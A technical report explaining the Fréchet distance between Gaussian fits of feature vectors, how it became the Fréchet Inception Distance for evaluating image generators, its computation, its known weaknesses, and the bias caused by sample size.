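# Fréchet distance between Gaussian fits of feature spaces as a metric for generative models, from FID for images to text embeddings

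## Background: from Fréchet's 1957 distance to a formula for Gaussians

A generative model learns from real examples, such as photographs or sentences, to produce new ones of the same kind. A generated photograph is hard to score because there is no correct answer to check it against, so one widespread method compares a set of generated examples with a set of real ones, called the reference set. A pretrained neural network turns each example into a list of numbers. The method then computes the mean and covariance of those numbers for each set, and measures the Fréchet distance between the two summaries. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and a larger value means a worse match.

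*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced this method for images as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), named after the image classifier that supplies the features. From 2018 researchers also applied it to text. The distance comes from a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and the formula that makes it quick to compute dates from 1982.

### Judging a generator by its samples

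Statisticians usually test a probabilistic model by its likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that it assigns to real data outside its training set. Many generators provide no way to compute this. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call a model implicit if it specifies only a procedure for generating data. The generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a classifier that learns to tell its outputs from real images, is implicit. It draws a random vector and passes it through a neural network that outputs an image. Computing the density at a given image would require finding all the random vectors that the network maps close to that image, which is infeasible for a deep network with more outputs than inputs.

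Drawing samples from such a model is easy, though. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan conclude that any method for comparing samples from the data with samples from the model can replace the missing likelihood. They were discussing training, but the same applies to evaluation. One family of methods they list is moment matching, which compares the two sets' averages and the averages of products of their coordinates. The Fréchet distance between Gaussians belongs to this family because it compares means and covariances, which are the first two moments. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) uses "model agnostic" for scores that treat the generator as a black box and need only its samples. Such a score can rank two generators that have nothing in common internally.

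An obvious alternative is to estimate the likelihood from the samples. The Parzen window method places a small Gaussian on every generated sample, adds the Gaussians up into a density, and evaluates real test data under it. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) advise against this method in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, samples from a crude k-means clustering model had a higher Parzen estimate (313 nats, a unit of log-likelihood) than samples from the true distribution (243 nats).

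Even an exact likelihood would not show whether a model's samples look right. Theis and colleagues consider an excellent image model mixed with white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is lower than the original model's by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats per image, whereas good models of 32 by 32 pixel images can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture therefore still scores well on likelihood, even though almost all its samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood on new data. This is a reason to score samples directly when the samples are what matters, even if a likelihood is available. For compression or filling in missing pixels, Theis and colleagues recommend testing the model on that task.

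### From pixels and words to feature vectors

Comparing two sets of samples requires a measure of how close items are, and raw pixels are a poor basis for one. Theis and colleagues cropped each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to its top-left 28 by 28 pixels. They then slid the crop window diagonally by one to four pixels and searched for the nearest original crop by Euclidean distance. In their example, a shift of only two pixels barely changed how the picture looked, but the nearest original crop came from a different photograph.

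Comparing texts by their words has a similar defect. "The film was dull" and "I found that movie boring" share no words but mean nearly the same thing, while adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Texts also differ in length, so they have no fixed set of coordinates to average over.

An encoder at least partly solves both problems. It is a pretrained network with frozen weights that maps an image or a text to a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. A network trained to recognise objects or predict missing words is expected to map items with similar content to nearby vectors. How well it does so depends on the network, so the choice of encoder is part of the definition of the score.

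Most encoders first produce many vectors per item, one for each region of an image or each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and a pooling rule turns these into a single vector. Suppose a network outputs (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) for a text of three tokens. Mean pooling gives (2, 2), maximum pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate and gives (3, 4), and last-token pooling gives (2, 4). Encoders modeled on BERT, a widely used text network, put a special token in front of the text, and users often take the output at that position, called the [CLS] vector. If the first of the three tokens were this special token, the pooled vector would be (1, 0). The four rules give four different vectors for the same text and network, so distances computed from them will also differ.

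Once every item is a vector $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of length $d$, two summaries describe the set:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - m)(x_i - m)^{\top}.$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the cloud of points. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is positive when features $j$ and $k$ tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. FID uses 2,048 features, so the mean has 2,048 entries and the covariance has about 2.1 million distinct ones. That is a lot to estimate from a few thousand samples, so the score depends on the number of samples.

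A Gaussian, or normal distribution, in $d$ dimensions is completely determined by its mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so fitting a Gaussian to a set of feature vectors means computing their mean and covariance.

### Fréchet's distance between probability laws

Two distances are named after Fréchet, and this report concerns the less well-known one, which compares probability distributions. The better-known one, from his 1906 doctoral thesis, compares curves. If a person and a dog walk along two curves without turning back, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the history of both distances and gives an example where they differ. It compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with the distribution of the square root of a uniform number. The quantiles of each distribution (the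 values below which given shares of the probability lie) form a path along the line from 0 to 1. The distance between these paths as curves is zero, because the walkers can adjust their speeds to stay together. The distributions still differ, because their probabilities determine the speed along each path, which the distance between curves ignores.

Fréchet's 1957 paper, which Wu translates in full, concerns probability distributions and builds on a proposal by Paul Lévy. Let $X$ follow one distribution and $Y$ the other. The two distributions determine how $X$ and $Y$ behave separately but not how they vary together, so many joint distributions are compatible with them. Modern authors call each of these joint distributions a coupling. A coupling is like a rule for pairing the members of one population with the members of another, and the distance comes from the pairing with the smallest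 average squared gap between partners. For two sets with the same number of points, this means matching the points one to one so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.

Fréchet worked with single numbers, where the algebra is short. If the laws have means $a$ and $a'$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the average squared gap under any pairing is

$$(a-a')^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2r\sigma\sigma',$$

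where $r$ is the correlation between partners. Only $r$ depends on the pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the highest correlation. Bass in 1955, for bounded variables, and Dall'Aglio in 1956, more generally, had shown that it matches in order: smallest with smallest, median with median, largest with largest. When the two laws have the same shape up to a shift and a stretch, matching in order makes $Y$ an increasing linear function of $X$, so $r$ equals 1 and the expression collapses to $(a-a')^2 + (\sigma-\sigma')^2$. Fréchet named the normal law as one example, alongside the Laplace and uniform laws.

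Other people had reached the same family of distances by other routes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric* entry lists Gini in 1914, Kantorovich in 1940, Vasershtein, whose name became "Wasserstein" in English, and Mallows, who brought the squared version into statistics. The squared-gap version is usually called the Wasserstein-2 distance. Fréchet and the others took a square root at the end, but machine-learning researchers omit it and use "Fréchet distance" to mean the squared quantity.

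### The formula in many dimensions

Feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and "matching in order" has no direct meaning there. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, solved the problem for Gaussians. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, reached the same result independently and learned of the other paper only while theirs was in proof. For Gaussians with means $m_1, m_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the Fréchet distance is

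$$\|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_2 - 2\operatorname{Tr}\big[(R\,\Sigma_2 R)^{1/2}\big], \qquad \text{with } R = \Sigma_1^{1/2}.$$

The term $\|m_1 - m_2\|^2$ is the squared straight-line distance between the two centres. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_2$ is the total variance of both clouds. The power $1/2$ denotes the matrix square root, so $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself. The subtracted term is the part of the variance that a good pairing of points can match. If the covariances are equal, it cancels the total variance and only the gap between the means remains. If both matrices are diagonal, meaning no two features correlate, the covariance part reduces to the sum over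 features of $(\sigma_j - \sigma'_j)^2$, the same form as in Fréchet's one-dimensional expression. Dowson and Landau point out that the square root of the covariance part is itself a distance between covariance matrices, known as the Bures metric.

Software often uses a slightly different expression. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* follows Dowson and Landau's abstract and has $\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}$ in the last term. The result is the same because $\Sigma_1\Sigma_2$ and $R\,\Sigma_2 R$ have the same eigenvalues, and the trace of each matrix's square root is the sum of the square roots of those eigenvalues. The distance also depends on the scale of the features, and multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies it by 100. We therefore can't tell which generator is better from a distance of 20 with one encoder and 2 with another.

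The derivation is worth following in outline, because it also reveals what the formula means for data that are not Gaussian. Let $\Psi$ be the table of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and those of $Y$. The average squared gap between partners is

$$\|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\Psi),$$

and again only $\Psi$ depends on the pairing. The task is to make $\operatorname{Tr}\Psi$ as large as possible. Subtract the means from $X$ and $Y$, and take any symmetric matrix $S$ with positive eigenvalues. The average of $\|S^{1/2}X - S^{-1/2}Y\|^2$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a ceiling:

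$$2\operatorname{Tr}\Psi \le \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1 S) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_2 S^{-1}).$$

Olkin and Pukelsheim, who obtain this inequality by matrix algebra, show that the lowest ceiling and the highest achievable $\operatorname{Tr}\Psi$ coincide. They meet when $Y = SX$, which requires $S\Sigma_1 S = \Sigma_2$. When $\Sigma_1$ is invertible, the solution is

$$S = R^{-1}\,(R\,\Sigma_2 R)^{1/2}\,R^{-1},$$

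and inserting it produces the last term of the formula.

The pairing $Y = SX$ is valid only if $SX$ has the distribution required of $Y$. For Gaussians it does, since a linear transformation of a Gaussian is also Gaussian. The best pairing therefore moves each point $x$ of the first cloud to $m_2 + S(x - m_1)$, a shift plus a stretch along perpendicular axes. This agrees with the more general Brenier's theorem, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) covers in detail. By that theorem, for squared distances and a starting distribution that has a density, there is exactly one best way to move the points, and it is given by the gradient of a convex function. The map above is the gradient of a convex quadratic.

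### Three worked examples

The distance between a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and one with mean 1 and variance 4 is $(0-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 1 + 1 = 2$, since the standard deviations are 1 and 2. It comes from pairing each value $X$ from the first distribution with $Y = 1 + 2X$ from the second, which leaves a gap of $1 + X$ whose average square is 2. Pairing values at random would give an average square of 6, and pairing the largest with the smallest would give 10.

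Correlations need two dimensions. Let both distributions have mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate, with correlation 0 in one and 0.8 in the other:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because $\Sigma_1$ is the identity, the last term involves only the square root of $\Sigma_2$, whose eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The distance is $4 - 2(\sqrt{1.8} + \sqrt{0.2})$, about 0.42. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both clouds, but the second cloud is stretched along one diagonal and squeezed along the other. Similarly, a generator may produce two features each as often as they occur in real photographs but put them in the same picture far too often, and the covariance term then increases the distance.

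The formula can give 0 for two different distributions if one of them is not Gaussian. A coin that takes the values $-1$ and $+1$ with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives exactly 0 between it and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, even though the coin takes only two values and the normal distribution is continuous. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance comes from matching values in order, which pairs negative draws from the normal distribution with $-1$ and positive draws with $+1$. The average squared gap is $2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.40, which is nearly as large as the 0.42 in the correlation example.

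The ceiling on $\operatorname{Tr}\Psi$ depends only on the covariances of the two distributions, so no pairing of any two distributions with those means and covariances can have a smaller average squared gap than the formula gives. Gelbrich proved this in 1990, and *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard reference, states that the distance between the two Gaussians is therefore a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance between the distributions they were fitted to. The bound is usually strict, because applying the matrix $S$ to the first distribution gives it the covariance of the second but generally not its shape, so even the best pairing has a larger average squared gap. Wu, summarising Gelbrich, adds that equality also holds outside the Gaussian family, for two distributions that share one elliptical profile and differ only in centre and stretch, such as uniform distributions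 on two ellipsoids. There is no particular reason to expect feature vectors from real and generated images to be related in this way.

Leaving aside errors from finite samples, a large Fréchet distance proves that the two sets of feature vectors come from distributions at least that far apart, but a distance near zero proves only that their means and covariances nearly agree. For example, a program that ignored images and drew random vectors from the Gaussian fitted to the reference set would score zero against that set, however the real feature vectors were distributed.

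## 2017: the Fréchet Inception Distance for images

In 2016 and 2017, most researchers compared image generators by their Inception Score. FID was designed to fix flaws in that score and uses the same neural network.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) wanted a substitute for human raters. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, they asked paid annotators to tell generated pictures from real ones and found that the results depended on how they set up the task. Annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, so the same generator looked worse.

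Their automatic score runs each generated image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image $x$ the network outputs a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for every class $y$. Averaging these probabilities over all generated images gives $p(y)$, the overall share of each class. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\Big).$$

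The sum is large when the classifier's prediction for the image is confident and differs from the average prediction. A high score therefore requires recognisable objects in individual images and many classes across the set. The exponential only spreads the values out.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog. If a generator makes both equally often and the classifier is certain every time, each image contributes $\log 2$ and the score is 2. If the classifier is only 90% certain, the score drops to about 1.44. A generator that makes only perfect dogs scores 1, and so does one that makes only blurs that the classifier splits evenly between the classes. With 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000, as Barratt and Sharma prove in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018). They also show that its logarithm is the mutual information between image and label, the average amount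 by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about its class.

Salimans and colleagues checked the Inception Score against human judgment. On CIFAR-10, annotators shown an equal mix of real and generated images sorted 78.7% of them correctly. When the researchers kept only the 1% of samples with the best Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the selected images were harder to tell from real ones. The researchers recommended computing the score on about 50,000 images because part of it measures variety. They also warned against optimising the score directly, which would produce adversarial examples, images that exploit quirks of the classifier.

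*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, by Martin Heusel and four colleagues, points out the more basic drawback that the Inception Score doesn't use real images. A generator that repeatedly outputs one perfect picture for each ImageNet class reaches the maximum of 1,000, whatever photographs it was supposed to imitate. Barratt and Sharma give an example with numbers instead of images. The real data come from two overlapping bell curves, and the classifier estimates which curve a number came from. A generator that outputs only very large positive and negative numbers scores higher than the real data, because the classifier assigns each of them to a curve with near certainty.

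The score is also hard to interpret on photographs unlike those in ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma measured the classifier's average uncertainty, which can be at most about 10 bits. It was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 for real CIFAR-10 images and 6.51 for random pixels, so by this measure real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet.

### From all expectations to two moments

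Heusel and colleagues start from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials are the classic family, and their averages are the moments of every order, starting with the mean and the covariance. Heusel and colleagues apply the polynomials to Inception features instead of raw pixels and keep only the first two moments, "for practical reasons".

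There are practical reasons to stop at the mean and covariance. The covariance has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the third moments, which are averages of products of three features, would add about 1.4 billion. That is too many to estimate well from 50,000 images, and they would be hard to store and compare.

FID needs a distribution to turn a mean and a covariance into a distance. It uses the Gaussian because that has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two statistics. This is a reasonable way to pick a distribution when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that the features are Gaussian. They can't be exactly Gaussian, because a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values and Inception's pooled features are never negative. They are averages of numbers that the network has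 already cut off at zero.

The argument also leaves two gaps. Equal moments of every order would only show that the feature vectors match, and different images can have the same feature vector. Two distributions can also share their first two moments while differing in the rest. *What FID Hides* (2026) shows how wide this second gap is by adjusting the pixels of 512 images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The results were visual noise, yet their FID was 24.7, better than that of 512 held-out real photographs. Ordinary generators aren't optimized this way, so the experiment shows what FID can miss in principle but doesn't measure how often normal comparisons of generators go wrong.

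### The algorithm

The official program, *fid.py*, takes colour images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and passes them to a frozen copy of Inception, which resizes them to 299 by 299 pixels. There are several ways to resize an image, and the choice matters. Generators also output fractional pixel values, which have to be rounded before the image is saved. A later PyTorch package, clean-fid, standardises both steps and has modes for reproducing scores from older programs.

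Inception then processes each image. Its last convolutional block produces an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers in every cell, and the last average-pooling layer, called pool_3, averages each of these numbers over the 64 cells to give a feature vector of 2,048 averages. FID does not use the classification layer that follows, so the predicted class, such as cat or dog, no longer enters the score directly.

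FID has to be computed with the same network every time. Heusel and colleagues used the same Inception file that Salimans and colleagues had used for the Inception Score, dated December 2015. The Inception model that comes with PyTorch, a neural network library, has different weights, dated March 2016, so pytorch-fid's *FID Inception weights* release hosts a converted copy of the older file. Barratt and Sharma showed that such differences can change the Inception Score. Using two versions of Inception-v3 that classify ImageNet about equally well, they got scores of 9.74 and 10.85 for the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs.

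Heusel and colleagues ran all training images through the network and computed the mean and covariance of the feature vectors to use as the reference. This step is needed only once per dataset. They published these statistics for CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a few other datasets, so other groups could skip the step and compare against the same reference.

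For the generator, they drew 50,000 images and computed the same two summaries, a mean and a covariance. An early draft of the paper used only 5,000 images, and from 2018 researchers questioned whether even 50,000 is enough. The program then puts the two means and two covariances into Dowson and Landau's formula. Because FID uses only these summaries, it can't score a single image. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate generated radiology images, lists this as one of FID's limitations.

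### The trace of the matrix root

Most of the formula is cheap to compute. The expensive part is $\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}$.

The product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric, so it may look doubtful that its square root is even real. It is, because the product has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix in Dowson and Landau's formula, and none of those is negative. *A Simplified Expression for Quantum Fidelity* (2023) uses the same fact in physics, where the square of this trace measures how similar two quantum states are. Suppose

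$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1\Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of the product add up to its trace, 10, and multiply to its determinant, 9, so they are 9 and 1. Their square roots add up to 4. The traces of the two covariances are 4 and 8, so the covariance part of the distance is $4 + 8 - 2\cdot 4 = 4$.

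The official program takes a longer route and computes the whole matrix root with a routine called sqrtm from SciPy, a library for scientific computing. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, explain how it works. The routine first writes the product as $QVQ^{\top}$, where $Q$ is a rotation and $V$ is triangular, with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. It then looks for a triangular matrix $U$ with $U^2 = V$. The diagonal entries of $U$ are the positive square roots of those of $V$, and the others follow one after another, moving away from the diagonal:

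$$U_{ij} = \frac{V_{ij} - \sum_{i<k<j} U_{ik}U_{kj}}{U_{ii} + U_{jj}}.$$

The matrix root is $QUQ^{\top}$. A rotation doesn't change the trace, so the off-diagonal entries of $U$ are unnecessary if only the trace is needed. TorchEval, PyTorch's evaluation library, avoids computing them by taking the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1\Sigma_2$ and adding up the real parts.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj speed up the calculation further for small sets. On their workstation, evaluating 10,000 generated images took about 20 seconds, half for the features and half for the matrix root. With only $m$ generated images, the nonzero eigenvalues of the 2,048 by 2,048 product are also the eigenvalues of an $m$ by $m$ matrix. Using the smaller matrix cut the time for the score from about 12 seconds to 0.23 for 128 images, but it saves little or nothing once there are more images than features, as in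 an ordinary evaluation. They also measured rounding errors on a problem whose known answer was 14,283. In 32-bit arithmetic, SciPy's routine was off by 175, more than 1%, while the eigenvalue method was almost exact. In SciPy's default 64-bit arithmetic, the error was negligible.

A covariance is singular when the feature vectors don't vary at all in some directions. This always happens with 2,048 images or fewer, because $n$ points vary in at most $n-1$ directions around their mean. The distance is still well defined, since a zero eigenvalue adds zero to the sum, but computing it can fail. When two eigenvalues are zero, the denominator of the fraction above is zero, and the routine can return infinite or undefined entries. Rounding can also turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny negative number, whose square root is imaginary.

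Programs deal with this in different ways. If the root contains a non-finite entry, *fid.py* prints a warning, adds 0.000001 to every diagonal entry of both covariances, and computes the root again. If imaginary parts appear, it drops them when those on the diagonal are below about 0.001 and otherwise stops with an error. The small addition changes the score slightly. In a direction where the generated features don't vary and the real ones have a variance of 0.01, the correct contribution to the trace is zero, but the addition makes it about 0.0001, which lowers the distance by 0.0002. A thousand such directions would lower it by 0.2.

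Ignite, another PyTorch library, has a cruder fallback for when the root isn't finite. It uses only the diagonals of the two covariances, which ignores all correlations between features. In the example above this gives about 3.24 instead of 4. The fallback can never give a higher score than the full formula, since the best pairing for all features together can't beat the best pairing for each feature separately. A user who doesn't notice the fallback could therefore report a misleadingly good score. Another option is to use an earlier layer of the network with fewer features. pytorch-fid allows this for small datasets, with the caution that such scores aren't comparable to ordinary FID and may no longer track visual quality.

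### Six ways to damage a photograph

To check that FID behaves sensibly, Heusel and colleagues damaged real photographs from CelebA by increasing amounts. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all of CelebA and compared them with those of 50,000 randomly chosen images after each kind of damage.

| Disturbance | What they did | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blended each image with random noise | Share of noise: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
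| Gaussian blur | Smoothed each image with a bell-shaped filter | Width of the filter: 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Placed five black rectangles at random positions | Size relative to the image: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
| Swirl | Twisted each image around its centre | Strength of the twist: 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | Turned randomly chosen pixels black or white | Share of pixels: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
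| ImageNet contamination | Replaced some of the faces with ImageNet photographs | Share replaced: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |

FID rose at every step for all six disturbances. For comparison, the team subtracted the Inception Score from an upper bound to get a distance that should also rise with the damage. This distance didn't rise reliably, and for some disturbances it fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. The contamination test shows why a score computed without real images has trouble here. ImageNet photographs come from a thousand classes, so mixing them into a set of faces should raise the Inception Score, even though the set becomes less like CelebA.

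Heusel and colleagues describe these results as agreement with both human judgment and the level of disturbance. The experiment supports the claim about disturbance much better than the one about human judgment, because they didn't ask anyone to rate the images. People would surely agree that a face with 75% noise looks worse than one with 25%, but the curves don't show how FID does on harder comparisons, such as whether a blurred set and a swirled set with the same FID look equally bad. They also don't cover the mistakes generators make, like a face with mismatched eyes in an otherwise clean photograph. In the contamination test every picture is a real photograph, so the rising score reflects the wrong subject, not poor quality. The human check on the Inception Score in 2016 was small, but people did look at generated images.

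The stronger claim, that FID correlates well with human judgement of visual quality, has nevertheless spread. It appears, for example, in the description of pytorch-fid that the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces. But *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews several critical studies, including one from 2023 which found that, on a dataset of faces, FID rates diffusion models (generators that start from noise and remove it step by step) lower than human viewers do. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which stronger distortions of the images led to a better FID, the opposite of the 2017 curves. It also cites a case where tuning a generator for the lowest FID gave the worst individual images according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. So the rising curves hold for the six disturbances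 and the one dataset that Heusel and colleagues tried, but not in general.

### The first scores and how FID became the standard

The main subject of the 2017 paper was a method for training GANs in which the generator and the classifier it trains against each have their own learning rate. Heusel and colleagues used FID to tell whether the method helped. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, the best FID on CelebA was 12.5 with the new method and 21.4 with the usual one. For WGAN-GP, a GAN with a more stable training objective, the scores on LSUN, a set of bedroom photographs, were 9.5 and 20.5. In an early draft, which used 5,000 generated images, the gap for DCGAN on CelebA was much smaller, 17.9 against 20.1. The scores clearly depend on the set-up, so those from different papers are comparable only if the set-up is the same.

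The paper also included a text generator, which generated all the characters in a sequence at once. The team had no version of FID for text, so they judged this model by comparing how often short character sequences occurred in its output and in real sentences.

FID took some time to replace the Inception Score. In January 2018 Barratt and Sharma still called the Inception Score the most widely used metric for image generators, and that May *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) described it as the current standard technique for evaluating GANs. By 2020, according to Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, researchers had evaluated hundreds of generative models with FID, and the best FID on CIFAR-10 was 7.01.

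FID probably became standard in part because it compares generated images with real ones, needs only samples, and works on datasets without labels, including ones whose subjects have no ImageNet class. Heusel and colleagues also released their code and the reference summaries, which made it easy for others to report the same metric. Once FID was standard, researchers kept using it partly because a new generator needs an FID to appear in the same table as older ones.

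Researchers still followed that convention in 2026. *M3-Score* names FID and the Kernel Inception Distance, a relative that uses the same features without fitting a Gaussian, as the most widely used metrics for image generators. Wu remarks that FID is now one of the two places where people usually first meet the term "Fréchet distance". But some researchers have begun to report FID only for comparison. *FeaTok* (2026), which presents a method for compressing images into tokens for a generator, gives its main results in a Fréchet score based on several networks and puts FID in an appendix. It also follows another convention by using different sampling settings for FID than for the main score, so the FID in such a paper may not describe the generator at the settings used for the other results.

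## 2018 to 2026: how the number of samples changes the score

The usual way of computing FID, from sample means and covariances, is a plug-in estimator. On average, it overestimates the true distance, even for a perfect generator, and the error grows as the number of images shrinks. This bias makes scores from different papers hard to compare, since some researchers use 50,000 generated images and others 10,000. It can also distort comparisons between generators that use the same number of images.

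### Where the bias comes from

The bias is easiest to see when the true distance is 0. Suppose the real feature vectors have $d$ coordinates and are known to follow $N(0, I)$, the normal distribution with mean zero, variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlations. Suppose the generator's feature vectors follow the same distribution, and we draw $n$ of them to compute the score.

The error in the sample mean adds very little to the score. Its square averages $1/n$ in each coordinate, which sums to $d/n$ over $d$ coordinates, or about 0.04 for FID's 2,048 features and 50,000 samples.

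The covariance adds far more. All eigenvalues of the true covariance are 1, but the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the sample covariance scatter around 1. The covariance part of the formula becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(\lambda_i + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda_i}\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(\sqrt{\lambda_i} - 1\big)^2.$$

No term can be negative, whether the sample variance is too high or too low, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, $\sqrt{\lambda} - 1$ is about half of $\lambda - 1$, so the sum is about a quarter of $\sum (\lambda_i - 1)^2$. That sum equals the squared errors of all $d^2$ entries of the sample covariance added together. The $d(d-1)$ entries off the diagonal have an average squared error of about $1/n$ each, and the $d$ entries on the diagonal have about $2/n$ each, which makes $d(d+1)/n$ in total. The expected score is therefore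 about

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4n}.$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 samples, the formula gives 0.04 from the mean and 20.98 from the covariance, so a perfect generator scores about 21. A typical entry of the sample covariance is off by less than 0.005, but the errors add up over 4.2 million entries. With 10,000 samples the formula gives about 105, and getting the score below 1 would take more than a million samples.

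The plug-in estimator is too high on average for any generator, as long as the reference mean and covariance are exact. The formula subtracts the trace of a matrix square root, which is a concave function of the generator's covariance. Random errors in the estimated covariance therefore lower the average of the subtracted term, which raises the average score.

Real features have a smaller bias than this example suggests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, expanded the formula for arbitrary covariances. For a generator that matches the reference, with variances $v_1, \dots, v_d$ along the eigenvectors of the covariance, their expansion gives a covariance bias of about

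$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} v_i + \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i v_j}{v_i + v_j}\Big].$$

The fraction for each pair of directions is never larger than the smaller of the two variances, so a pair contributes much only if the features vary a lot in both directions. If we keep the total variance at 2,048 but put all of it into 200 directions, the bias with 50,000 samples falls from 21 to about 2. Inception's features are strongly correlated on photographs, and most of their variance lies in relatively few directions.

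The bias is still visible in real data. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance between them should be about 0. With 10,000 images from each, the FID was still about 8.1 and was still falling as the number of images grew. Uncorrelated features of variance 1 would have given about 210, a figure that includes sampling errors in both covariances.

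### Fewer samples than dimensions

The approximation above assumes that the sample eigenvalues are close to 1, which is false when there are few samples. If $n \le d$, the sample covariance is singular and has at least $d-n+1$ zero eigenvalues. In the $N(0, I)$ example, each of these adds exactly $(0-1)^2 = 1$ to the score.

With 1,000 samples and 2,048 features, the sample has no variance in 1,049 directions, and each of these adds 1 to the score. The other 999 directions contain all of the sample's variance, so their variances average about 2 instead of 1, which adds roughly 370 more. The perfect generator therefore scores about 1,420.

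When the reference has unequal variances, the missing directions add to the score at least the reference variance in those directions. No pairing of points can avoid this, because the generated points all have the same coordinate in those directions while the real points differ. This part of the score depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on their quality. It affects small test sets most, such as those researchers used for dialogue systems in 2021.

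### When 50,000 samples rank two models wrongly

The bias depends on the generator, so it can change rankings. If the reference has variance $a$ in every direction and the generator has variance $b$, the sample eigenvalues become $b\lambda_i$, and the covariance part of the score is $\sum (\sqrt{b\lambda_i} - \sqrt{a})^2$. On average this exceeds the true value by $\sqrt{ab}$ times the covariance bias in the first example. For the same number of samples, a generator with less variety therefore has a smaller bias.

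The number of samples can reverse a ranking even when each sample is a single number. Bińkowski and colleagues compare two generators with a reference, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One generator is perfect. The other has the right mean but a standard deviation of $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of samples. For $m = 10$, the narrower generator has a true distance of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, but its average score from ten samples is about 0.140, lower than the perfect generator's average of about 0.155.

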